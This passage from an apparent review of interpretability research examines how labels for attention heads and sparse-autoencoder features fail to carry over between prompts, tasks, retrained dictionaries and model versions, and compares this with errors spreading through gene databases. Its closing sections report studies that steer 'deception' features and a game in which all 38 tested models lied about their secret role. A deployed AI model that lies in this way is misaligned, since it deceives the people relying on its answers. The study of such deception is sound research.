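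Suppose one prompt asks for the time two hours after five o'clock and another asks for the time two hours before five o'clock. If the head's output means "add", copying it from the first prompt into the second should push the model's answer from three o'clock towards seven. When Quirke did this with matched pairs of questions, the log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. Without further checks, this would look like a successful transfer of addition.

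The control experiment moved the head's output between prompts that require the same computation. If the head carried only information about the operation, this should have had no effect. But the log-probability of the source answer rose by 1.338, which multiplies its probability by about 3.8. This effect was larger than the one attributed to switching from subtraction to addition. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers also rose, including impossible ones. Quirke concludes that the head carries broad information about the prompt its output came from. The label "time-addition head" would have been wrong, though three of the four kinds of evidence seemed to support it.

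No other head passed either. The table lists heads for which restoring the output over the prompt repaired most of the damage.

| Model and task | Damage repaired | Change in the source answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 82% | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, digits | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison (layer 8) | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison (layer 6) | 104% | −0.02 |
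| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 95% | Controls moved about as much |

Selectivity can depend on how one measures it. Another Qwen head looked specific to arithmetic in the original search, which measured the probability of the right answer. When Quirke checked the model's answers on a larger set of questions, the damage was about nine percentage points on arithmetic and up to ten on other tasks, mostly on clock times. This head acts while the model produces an answer and seems to support the right answer in general.

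These negative results are incomplete, because Quirke ran the full transfer test with its controls on only about 8 of the 15 planned combinations of model and task. Those eight include every model and every task. The transfer results for heads also lack complete confidence intervals.

The test may also have been unable to detect a successful transfer. To check, Quirke applied related methods to cases known to contain a transferable signal. In Qwen, adding a known task direction to a prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, which is the harder condition under which the heads were tested.

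The other check used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model developed a compact signal for the operation, and transferring that signal switched the answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs developed no strong signal, so they provided no evidence on whether the test works. Both checks changed the model's overall activations, not the output of a single head. Nobody has yet shown, in a full-sized model, that the method would recognise a head whose signal for the operation is strong enough to override the written question.

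The study therefore supports the fairly narrow but useful claim that necessity, readability and repair, even together, are not evidence of transfer. The heads may still have a stable role because, as with features that support copying, the operation may stay the same while the output differs from prompt to prompt. Moving a name mover's output elsewhere would carry over the name but not the copying operation.

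### The same facts with a different question

Quirke moved outputs between prompts, whereas Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the information in the prompt fixed and changed what the model had to do with it. Each prompt states whether there are links from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C, where A, B and C stand for points with made-up names. Under one instruction, the model must determine whether both steps of the path from A through B to C exist. Under the other, it must determine only whether the direct link from A to C exists. Since only the instruction differs, any change in what the heads do must come from it.

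The researchers picked three heads at increasing depth in each of five models. To measure one head's influence on a later one, they pushed its output a fixed distance in each direction and recorded how far the later head's output moved. In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the third more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, when the question changed from the path to the direct link. Its fairly clear negative influence on the second head almost disappeared, going from −0.0145 to 0.0010. The pattern of influence also changed in the other four models, though in different places.

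Changing the instruction also changes the text, so the heads might simply react to the new words. For a stricter test, Mohapatra and Bassett asked Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B a simpler pair of questions, "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" and the same question about Fact 2. They calculated the average difference between the activations for the two questions and added it before layer 12, while the prompt still asked about Fact 1. They also did the reverse.

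The edit made each model give the answer for the other fact on all 512 prompts where the two questions have opposite answers, and each model stayed correct on all 512 where the answers agree. Random edits of the same size changed none of the answers.

The researchers then changed one fact at a time and measured the mean squared change in the output of each of the second and third heads, both of which come after the edit. The written question was about Fact 1 throughout.

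| Head | Response to Fact 1, before and after the edit | Response to Fact 2, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, second head | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, third head | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, second head | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, third head | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

Someone who had studied Gemma's third head using only the first question could have labelled it "reads the link from A to B". That label would have passed every test on new prompts of the same kind, but it would have been almost completely wrong once the model's internal task changed. "Responds to the fact in question" fits both conditions. As with the name movers, a more general label still applies when the context changes, but researchers can find it only by varying the task. Most heads in the later layers of both models also shifted towards the newly selected fact.

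A head can respond strongly to a fact without determining the answer. When the researchers restored a single head to its original output and left the edit in place, they reversed at most 1.6% of the change in the answer's score. The information evidently travels through the model along many routes.

The last question was whether the second head's effect on the third depends on the task too. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett pushed the second head's output along two directions and recorded how the third responded. From these measurements they built a response map, a matrix that converts any change in the second head into a predicted change in the third:

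predicted change in third head = M × change in second head

They built one map before the edit and one after it. They then separately replaced the second head's output with its value from a prompt where one fact was different, and compared two predictions of the result. One prediction used the map for the current condition, and the other used the average of the two maps, which is roughly equivalent to assuming that the head has a single role across both tasks. The table gives the mean squared errors of both predictions and the error from predicting no change in the third head.

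| Prediction | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |
| Average of both maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Map for the current condition | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |

Using the map for the current condition instead of the average map reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma and by 5.0% in Qwen. Both reductions are statistically reliable, but they differ greatly in practical importance. In Gemma, the map for the current condition removed about 82% of the error made by predicting no change, so it describes the link between the two heads well, and ignoring the task makes the description much worse. In Qwen, it removed only about 19% of that error, and the average map removed 15%. This kind of map therefore misses most of what happens between the two Qwen heads, perhaps because the response is not proportional to the push or because the two directions miss the part of the output that matters.

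The 5.0% is therefore poor evidence that the heads in Qwen interact in nearly the same way in both tasks. When a method predicts little to begin with, adding information about the task can't improve its predictions much. A different measurement found a clear change in Qwen. After the edit, the pattern of influence among the selected components moved most of the way towards the pattern for the other question, and the squared distance between them fell by 77% (93% in Gemma).

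The researchers also had to build every map from measurements on the same prompt for which it predicted a head's effects. The results show how much accuracy is lost by ignoring the task, but they don't yet provide a way to predict a head's effects on a new prompt.

In a final experiment, the other facts in the prompt changed a head's effect even though the instruction stayed the same. After further training on such puzzles, Gemma and Qwen had to output true if two particular links were both present and false otherwise. The researchers applied an identical push to the second head, representing the appearance of one link, which would change the right answer to true only if the other link was already present. The third head's mean squared response was larger when the other link was present than when it was missing, by a factor of 1.40 in Gemma and 1.53 in Qwen. In Gemma, after correction for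 random pushes, the increase appeared for only one of the two links.

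## When one label names many different components

Reusing a label also assumes that it refers to the same component in the new context as in the old one. In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew exactly which neuron, feature or head they were testing. Someone who has only the label may not know, because many features can share a label and because retraining the dictionary or the model changes the features.

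### 101 features called "plural nouns"

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan McCann examined 722 features that had only 235 distinct labels among them. The features come from two models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, and researchers had labelled them by hand, usually in three words or fewer. Of these features, 82.1% share a label with at least one other. More than half of the labels occur just once, so most of the sharing comes from a few common ones. The most common, "plural nouns", is used for 101 features.

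Those 101 features come from 18 sites in the two models. A site is a layer together with one of four places to read activations, such as the output of the attention heads. Each SAE covers a single site, so features at different sites are different features even if they respond to the same words. The annotators' notes, which a directory that shows only labels leaves out, also record differences between the features. Some fire in algebra, some fire in several languages, and some predict particular words such as "are". Only 70 features in the whole collection have a note, and 39 of those notes qualify the label with words like "mostly" or "except".

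McCann also measures how far a label narrows down the choice of feature, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, so it takes log₂ N bits to pick one feature out of N. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. On average, the labels therefore supply

I = log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

where the sum runs over the different labels and n is the number of features with each label.

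Suppose a collection has four features, labelled "plural nouns", "plural nouns", "she" and "he". Identifying one of the four takes 2 bits of information. The labels "she" and "he" each identify a single feature, but "plural nouns" leaves two candidates, so 1 bit is missing. Half of the features have that label, so on average 0.5 bits are missing and the labels supply the other 1.5. They would supply all 2 bits if they were all different and none if they were all the same.

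Identifying a feature in the real collection takes 9.50 bits, and the labels supply 6.65 of them (70%). The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

This calculation assumes that the reader knows only the label. Someone who also knows the site has fewer features to choose from, since the 101 "plural nouns" features average fewer than six per site. On the other hand, the measure treats labels as different unless they match word for word. It counts "promotes plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as two labels, although few readers could tell which feature each one referred to.

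### A collection built around grammar

The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAE features instead of whole attention heads. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They traced and labelled the features behind this choice in four sentence structures. In each model, the circuits for two of the structures shared over 85% of their features. They also labelled features from two other behaviours, one of which was continuing a numbered sequence, and from a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses.

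This selection almost certainly exaggerates how often features share a label. The 15 most common labels cover 45% of the collection, and all 15 concern singular and plural or grammatical gender. A model choosing between "has" and "have" needs information about number in many places, so a search for the features behind that choice will find many that represent number. The few hundred labelled features have similar roles and are a tiny sample of the more than one million in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used for Gemma.

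The 82.1% is therefore not an estimate for a whole dictionary. McCann accepts that the exact figures are specific to this collection, but expects automatic labels to repeat even more often because automatic labellers see less evidence about each feature. But automatic labels also tend to be longer, which should make exact repeats rarer. Nobody has yet measured this at scale, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

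Whether shared labels cause trouble also depends on their purpose. According to the code repository for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the labels mainly serve to draw diagrams of circuits, where a repeated label shows that several features belong together. It also didn't matter if several features deserved the same label when Marks and colleagues removed a whole group of them from a classifier. They had trained the classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and it learned to rely on gender. They then inspected the 67 features in the Pythia version and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, such as those for gendered words. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

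A shared label matters when a claim is about one particular feature. If a paper reports that a model uses a "plural nouns" feature to choose its verb, a reader who looks up that label in this collection will find 101 candidates. An experiment on the wrong one could seem to refute a correct finding.

### Scoring a label against similar features

The usual scores, such as detection, cannot reveal this problem because they depend only on the label and one feature's activations. Two features with the same label that fire on the same test excerpts must get the same score, even if they affect the output differently. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" shows that the label predicts one feature's activations well, but it might predict those of the other 100 equally well.

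McCann proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether a label can tell its feature from similar ones:

1. Find the features that fire on nearly the same texts as the labelled feature.
2. For each of them, collect pairs of texts. The labelled feature fires on only the first text in each pair, and the similar feature fires on only the second.
3. Give a language model the label and have it rate how likely the labelled feature is to fire on each text.
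4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the first text gets the higher rating.

One feature might fire on plural nouns in algebra and another on plural nouns in the news. Suppose a language model has to use the first feature's label to pick which of two texts activates it, "the roots of both equations" or "the ministers resigned". The label "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, so the model can only guess and will be right about half the time. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", it should nearly always be right.

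*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, counts the ability to distinguish a feature from similar ones among the stronger kinds of evidence for a label. But McCann has not yet tried the discrimination score on real features, and estimates that with eight similar features and four pairs for each, it would take about 32 times as much compute as detection. The score also depends on the features chosen for comparison. If two features fire on exactly the same texts, there are no pairs to test, so the method cannot distinguish them.

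The paper also suggests a correction that takes much less work, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. This penalizes shared labels too heavily. A perfect label shared by two features would drop from 1.0 to 0.5, the score a useless label gets by chance when only one feature has it. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall below 0.01, although the label narrows 722 candidates to 101 and so supplies about 30% of the bits needed to identify a feature. Rewording the label as "nouns in the plural" would remove the penalty without making the label more informative. A label's score would also fall whenever someone gave the same label to another feature. It would be better to report the unadjusted score along with the number of features that share the label.

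### Different features from the same data

Even a label that is unique within its dictionary may have no counterpart in another dictionary for the same model. SAE training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed.

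The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one has no special connection to feature 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore used an algorithm that pairs the features of two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. Each feature has one direction that the SAE uses to detect it and another that the SAE adds to the reconstruction. The researchers ran the pairing once for each kind of direction and counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

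By this standard, two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3.1 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one were missing from all the others.

Some of the missing features are meaningful. One, labelled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865 on detection. Its partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to one or a few characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, and features that recur in more dictionaries have better label scores on average. Closely matched features can also have different labels. In another pair, with a similarity of 0.97, both features responded to adverbs such as "often", but their automatic labels were worded differently.

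Other groups have found much more agreement, mostly with smaller dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 features, which sorts sentences from a model's reasoning into types. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared seeds at three dictionary sizes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared.

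| Study | Features in the dictionary | Share found again with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | about 75% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia | 32,768 | 42% |
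| Paulo and Belrose, Llama | about 131,000 | 30% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different models and slightly different rules for a match. But Paulo and Belrose also varied dictionary size alone and found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Overlap also fell when they allowed more features to be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement for GPT-2 with smaller ReLU dictionaries. Because the share varies this much, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting it in every SAE evaluation.

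The features that fail to reappear usually matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable features, which recur in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, with unstable ones, which recur in at most 5%. Stable features fire more than twice as often, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable ones still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the labels of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the label text. If a label describes a fragment of a word, a new dictionary is therefore more likely to lack the feature.

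When a feature is unstable, other dictionaries may still capture the information it represents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different dictionaries lie in largely the same region of the activation space, even though the individual directions differ. A label for an unstable feature in one dictionary may therefore not fit any single feature in another.

A broad feature in a small SAE dictionary may be replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a "plural nouns" feature might become separate features for plurals in algebra and in the news. If a team then picks the feature still labeled "plural nouns", that feature may cover only part of what the old one covered. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 59.2% of the features in the 512-entry dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary.

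This risk arises when someone trains a new dictionary or switches to a new release, then searches for the old label. It does not affect someone who uses the same SAE file on the same model as the person who wrote the label. Finding a match with a similar direction reduces the risk, but a feature can have the wrong label in every dictionary where it appears because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, recurrence does not validate a feature's meaning.

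### From one model version to the next

Training a new SAE for every version of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often apply the original one to a later version. The dictionary stays the same, but the model's activations may have changed. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this practice on Dream-7B, a model that generates text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It inserted two SAEs into the chat version, one trained on the base model and one on the chat version itself, and compared how much each harmed the model's predictions. The base SAE worked about as well as the chat SAE at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest one.

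This shows that the old dictionary as a whole can still describe the new activations, but it doesn't test any label.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied published SAEs to models after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less computation to run. On the original Gemma 3 1B, the SAE left 1.1% of the variation in the activations unexplained. After half the weights were removed, it left 2.4% unexplained with a pruning method called Wanda and 7.7% with a cruder method that removes the smallest weights. With the cruder method, the average number of active features per token also fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Many labelled features no longer fired where they used to, so anyone using one of them as an alarm would have missed those cases.

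Other researchers use the original labels to describe what further training has changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and used the original model's SAE to find the features that each task disrupted. The SAE stays the same, so the study correctly attributes any change in a feature's value to the model, but the old label may no longer fit. If training leads the model to use an old direction for something new, the feature's value will change and the old label will misdescribe the change.

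A label that researchers tested directly has better evidence. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features in Gemma 2 models that fire on familiar names, such as the film "12 Angry Men", and others that fire on unfamiliar names, such as "20 Angry Men". Both kinds of feature worked for films, cities, songs and sports players. The features came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the base model, but steering with them also changed how often the chat version declined to answer questions.

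A separately trained model is a harder case, because it has no copy of the original feature. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), Vicentino looked for an "entity recognition" feature in Qwen3.6-27B, using an SAE for that model. The best feature scored 0.814 at separating known from unknown names, meaning it would rank a random known name and a random unknown one correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two simple probes scored 0.887 and 0.859, but the differences were within the statistical uncertainty. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle layers.

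The result suggests that both models have features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. But the old label only described what kind of feature to look for, and finding one in Qwen required a new test.

Vicentino then tried to use the feature to make Qwen better at declining questions it could not answer, but steering with it had no effect on this. Removing 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations from that of removing 200 random ones. The removal had made the model invent more answers, though it looked like a success until Claude checked whether the answers were correct. On questions about known names, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and right answers had fallen from 8% to 0%.

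The comparison with random features showed that these 200 had a special effect, but not that it was the intended one. The word "known" also calls for caution, because Qwen gave few correct answers about these names even before the intervention (the starting figure was 8%). The feature may therefore track whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model can answer a question about it.

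## How a wrong label spreads through later work

A wrong label can mislead people who never look at the component it describes. Someone copies the label to a new entry without its evidence, and someone else uses the copy to support another label. Correcting the original entry then changes neither the copy nor the label based on it. Biologists have traced a few such errors from entry to entry, and a short calculation shows how they can accumulate.

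### Errors that biologists have traced

Copying is hard to detect because a copied description usually looks the same as an original one, but a repeated spelling mistake can reveal it. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries described as "putaitve" instead of "putative", the usual word for an inferred function. Many people are unlikely to have made this mistake independently, so software probably copied it. Sixty-two of the proteins fall into eight groups of similar sequences, which fits a program copying descriptions between similar proteins. Six of the eight groups come from a single genome project, so much of the copying may have happened there. The misspelling is harmless, but a wrong function could have spread the same way without standing out.

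Promponas and colleagues also followed a more serious error. In May 2010 a database released an entry for a fungal protein that seemed to consist of Nup75, a building block of the pores in the membrane around the cell nucleus, joined to the enzyme aconitase. The researchers found no evidence in the sequencing data that the aconitase part belongs there, and they attribute such cases mainly to mistakes in assembling a genome from short fragments.

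Between November 2012 and April 2014, four more entries appeared that described proteins from other fungi as aconitases. These are real Nup75 proteins with no apparent relation to aconitase. They presumably matched the Nup75 half of the 2010 entry and were given the name of the other half. If so, copying the name introduced a new error, because the name would have been wrong for these four proteins even if the 2010 entry had been right.

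A label in a database can also end up being used as evidence for itself. Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013), in *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, traced the history of the yeast enzyme DAL3, which breaks down a nitrogen compound and releases urea. Early papers called it "ureidoglycolate hydrolase". In 1992 the body that names enzymes gave that name to a different enzyme, known from plants, which releases ammonia. A year later the curated database Swiss-Prot listed DAL3 under the ammonia reaction, although the paper it cited had not specified a reaction. Software then copied the label to thousands of similar genes.

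One of these was a gene in *E. coli*. The first team to study it could not have noticed the error, because their test could not distinguish the two reactions. Another team later determined the three-dimensional structure of the gene's protein and, in their paper, repeated the ammonia reaction from the databases. The databases then cited this paper as evidence for the label. This made the label seem to have experimental support, although the experiment had established only the protein's shape.

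When Percudani and colleagues tested the reaction, the *E. coli* protein released no ammonia until they added a second enzyme that splits urea, which showed that the protein produces urea. Another laboratory had already reported this, and several papers had described the reaction correctly, but the wrong label stayed in most databases for about 20 years. Because of it, researchers studying a fungus that causes a dangerous lung disease interpreted their experiments as if the fungus's version of the enzyme released ammonia, which can help a microbe cause disease.

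### Why a correction does not follow the copies

Each database entry stores its own copy of a description, usually with no link to the entry it came from. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* observes that when curators update a source record, the records derived from it often stay the same. Dai and colleagues write that once a function label has reached genes in other species, nobody can "recall" it the way a company recalls a product. If someone corrected the "mandelate racemase" entry that probably belongs with the fuconate dehydratases, the eleven similar entries would still have the wrong name.

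Recalculating a label from its sources avoids this problem. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a program that assigned a protein to the wrong enzyme class because a similar protein had the wrong label. When the researchers corrected the similar protein's label and recalculated, the program assigned the first protein to the right class.

Copying between databases also creates a false impression of agreement. In the enolase superfamily, Schnoes and colleagues found average error rates of 24%, 22% and 22% in three databases. These databases shared many identical sequences with identical labels, so finding a label in all three is little more evidence than finding it in one. *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* (2017) found that reuse of descriptive text is common within many databases and detectable between them.

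### How small errors add up

Gilks, Audit and colleagues call this process percolation. Their first paper on it, from 2002, developed a probabilistic theory and applied it to a simple database, in which a new sequence receives the label of the closest sequence already there. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (2005) extends the theory to databases organised as a hierarchy.

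A simpler model is enough to show the main effect. Suppose a database grows one label at a time. A share a of the new labels come from experiments, and a share t of those are wrong. The rest are copies of labels picked at random from the database. A copy of a wrong label is always wrong, and a copy of a right label is wrong with probability e, because similar proteins can have different functions. If a share w of the existing labels are wrong, the probability that the next label is wrong is

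q = a·t + (1 − a)·(w + (1 − w)·e)

The share of wrong labels rises as long as q is larger than w, and it stops changing when the two are equal. Setting q = w and solving for w gives the share in the long run:

w = (a·t + (1 − a)·e) / (a + (1 − a)·e)

Suppose a fraction t = 2% of tested labels are wrong, and copying a correct label to a new context makes it wrong with probability e = 5%. If half of new labels are tested and the rest are copied, the share of wrong labels approaches 7%. If only a tenth are tested, it approaches 32%, even though no single step has an error rate above 5%, because labels are then, on average, more copies removed from an experiment. A label k copies removed from an experiment is correct with probability (1 − t)·(1 − e)ᵏ, which falls to about half after 13 copies.

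A database can take a very long time to reach these values, because each new label has less influence on the average as the database grows. If the database grows by a factor G, the distance from the long-run value shrinks by a factor of

G^(a + (1 − a)·e)

When a tenth of new labels are tested, the exponent is 0.145, and the database has to grow to about 120 times its size to halve the remaining distance. The table shows the share of labels that are wrong in a database that starts with only tested labels.

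| Share of new labels tested | After 100-fold growth | After 1,000-fold growth | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 17% | 21% | 32% |
| 1% | 22% | 29% | 84% |

The bottom row may be closest to real gene databases. *We need to keep a reproducible trace of facts, predictions, and hypotheses* (Kasif and Roberts, 2020) reports that the COMBREX project could trace only about 1% of the function labels on bacterial genes to a published experiment. However, the 84% is not a forecast, because the model database is still far from that figure even after growing a thousandfold.

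The model also leaves out everything that people do to limit errors. Nobody ever corrects a label in it, and software picks a source at random instead of preferring a close match or a tested one. The choice of source makes a big difference. If every copy came directly from a tested label, the wrong share with a tenth of labels tested would be

a·t + (1 − a)·(t + (1 − t)·e) ≈ 6%

instead of 32%. In practice this rule would raise e, because the nearest tested protein is often only distantly related, as it was for most of the supposed S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases. The model also assumes that errors occur independently, whereas a flaw in one widely used program can produce many at once.

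When a program learns from existing labels, adding one labeled example can change many of the labels it assigns. Muralidharan, Fox and Pop (2024), in *The impact of transitive annotation on the training of taxonomic classifiers*, studied a program that assigns bacteria to genera from a stretch of DNA. They added a single sequence to its training data, with the label the program had chosen for it, and then retrained the program. In one case, the retrained program moved 1,596 of the 1,811 *Dialister* sequences to the genus *Allisonella*.

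This case is not typical, because the added sequence was artificial. It came from a series that turns a member of one genus into a member of the other one letter at a time. Muralidharan and colleagues also added 995 real sequences one by one, each with a close relative in a different genus. Each addition changed, on average, about 233 of roughly 112,000 labels. They counted changed labels, not wrong ones, but none of the changes came from new evidence about the bacteria, because the program itself had labeled the added sequences. Genera with many training sequences were less susceptible to these changes.

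In *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) concede that old warnings about errors spreading through databases may seem overstated in hindsight, since biology has made great progress with these databases. Some errors cancel out or disappear in the volume of data, and careful follow-up experiments catch others. But such experiments are expensive, and Pop and colleagues add that the damage may be underestimated because few people have tried to measure database errors systematically.

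### Genes and model components compared

Most labels in a gene database are copied from other labels, whereas software usually writes each label in a directory of SAE features from the texts that activate that feature. In the model above, a is then close to 1, so the share of wrong labels stays near t however large the directory becomes, and the 32% in the example does not apply. The share may still be high, because labels written from top-activating texts are often inaccurate.

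Researchers in some parts of interpretability also copy labels. A team may match the features of a new dictionary to those of an old one and keep the old labels, or apply a base model's labels to a later version. Each step can introduce new errors, as copying between species does. Training a labelling program on a directory's existing labels would carry the same risk as using the bacteria classifier.

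More often, an error passes from a label to a conclusion. Public directories make this easy, because a researcher can search for "deception" and start steering with the listed features without reading the texts behind their labels. If a single program wrote all those labels from top-activating texts, it may also have made the same mistake in each one, such as labeling a feature "deception" when it responds to stories about liars. Ten features with similar labels are then not ten independent pieces of evidence. Language models that use labels to write explanations of a circuit can pass on an error before any person has seen it.

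Testing can also become circular. Kasif and Roberts warn that biologists sometimes validate a prediction method on labels predicted by an earlier method, so agreement may only show that both methods make the same mistakes. The same can happen when researchers judge a new labelling method by how well it matches the labels already in a directory.

Repeating an experiment is much easier on a model than on a protein. Rembeza and Engqvist had to leave nearly half of the proteins they made untested. Someone with a copy of an open model and its SAE can test a feature on thousands of new sentences, and every copy of the model has the same weights. A doubtful label is therefore easy to check as long as the model is available. Outside researchers can't run such tests on closed models, and online services may shut down.

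The results of easy checks also have to reach the people who rely on the label. The correct label for DAL3 was in print for years while most databases had the wrong one.

We can't infer from the gene figures how often reused labels mislead interpretability researchers. Schnoes and colleagues could count errors because they had well-studied enzyme families to compare against, and they could track the rise over time because the entries were dated. A similar count for features would need a set of thoroughly tested labels and a record of the later work that relied on each one.

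### Suppressing "deception" and hearing about experience

Two studies from 2025 show that findings can depend heavily on a single word in a directory of feature labels. Both used tools from the interpretability company Goodfire to steer features with labels about deception in the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tested when language models claim to have experiences. They told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focusing, let them write, and then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Each model reported an experience in 66% to 100% of its 50 trials. In the control conditions, the models wrote about Roman history, generated ideas about consciousness, or were asked the question directly. Six of the seven models almost never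 reported an experience in these conditions, but Claude 4 Opus did in every trial where it was asked directly.

These reports might be role-play, with the model acting the part of a conscious machine. To test this, Berg and colleagues gave Llama the same instruction and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" while steering it with features whose labels mention deception or role-play, such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". They varied the steering strength from −0.6 to +0.6 and ran each setting ten times.

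Suppressing any one of six representative features brought Llama's share of "yes" answers close to 100%, and amplifying it sharply reduced that share. If Llama's claims of consciousness were role-play, suppressing these features should have made those claims rarer. On its face, this suggests that the model is acting when it denies being conscious, not when it claims to be. Berg and colleagues say their findings are not direct evidence of consciousness.

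Positive and negative steering had opposite effects, which is one point in the result's favor. Steering the "AI self-disclaimer" feature in Qwen, by contrast, made disclaimers rarer in both directions. Subtracting these directions makes Llama more likely to say that it is conscious, whatever the features are called.

The argument against role-play depends on the labels meaning that the features make the model itself deceive or play a part when it answers questions about itself. A feature that fires on text about deception, such as a spy novel or an article on fraud, would not be enough. The argument also requires that this effect alone changes the answer. Berg and colleagues note that many chat models have been trained to deny being conscious. If the features support that trained denial, or the cautious tone that goes with it, suppressing them would produce more "yes" answers whether the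 denial was honest or not.

To check their reading, Berg and colleagues used more than one feature and also steered with randomly chosen groups of features. This makes it unlikely that a single badly labelled feature explains their result, but it helps less if all the labels share the same flaw.

They also applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, because features for dishonesty in general should affect answers on other subjects too. This test is useful because it tries the label in a new context and could show that the features affect only talk about consciousness. But a model can fail a TruthfulQA question without any deception, because it has learned a popular myth. A change in the score would therefore show that the features influence accuracy, but not whether they make the model say things that conflict with its own information.

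The models also differ, since the reports in the first experiment came from GPT, Claude and Gemini, while the features belong to Llama. Using these features to explain those reports assumes that the other models contain similar features with similar effects.

### Lies that "deception" features did not stop

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features with such labels are related to lying. They adapted a party game in which one player is secretly the leader of the bad side. They gave the model an invented record of six rounds in which it had that role. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. Admitting the truth would probably lose the game, and the rules included a law against lying, but nothing enforced it.

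All 38 models they tested lied at least once. This shows that the game can elicit lies from many models, but not how often each one lies, because runs per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies in 10% of runs has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 runs and a 19% chance in two. The researchers give no error bars for this reason, and call their findings preliminary. They also lost some of their data when an account and a hosting platform closed.

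They then looked at labelled features in the open model Gemma while it lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the examples. Only one of the expected features, "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably.

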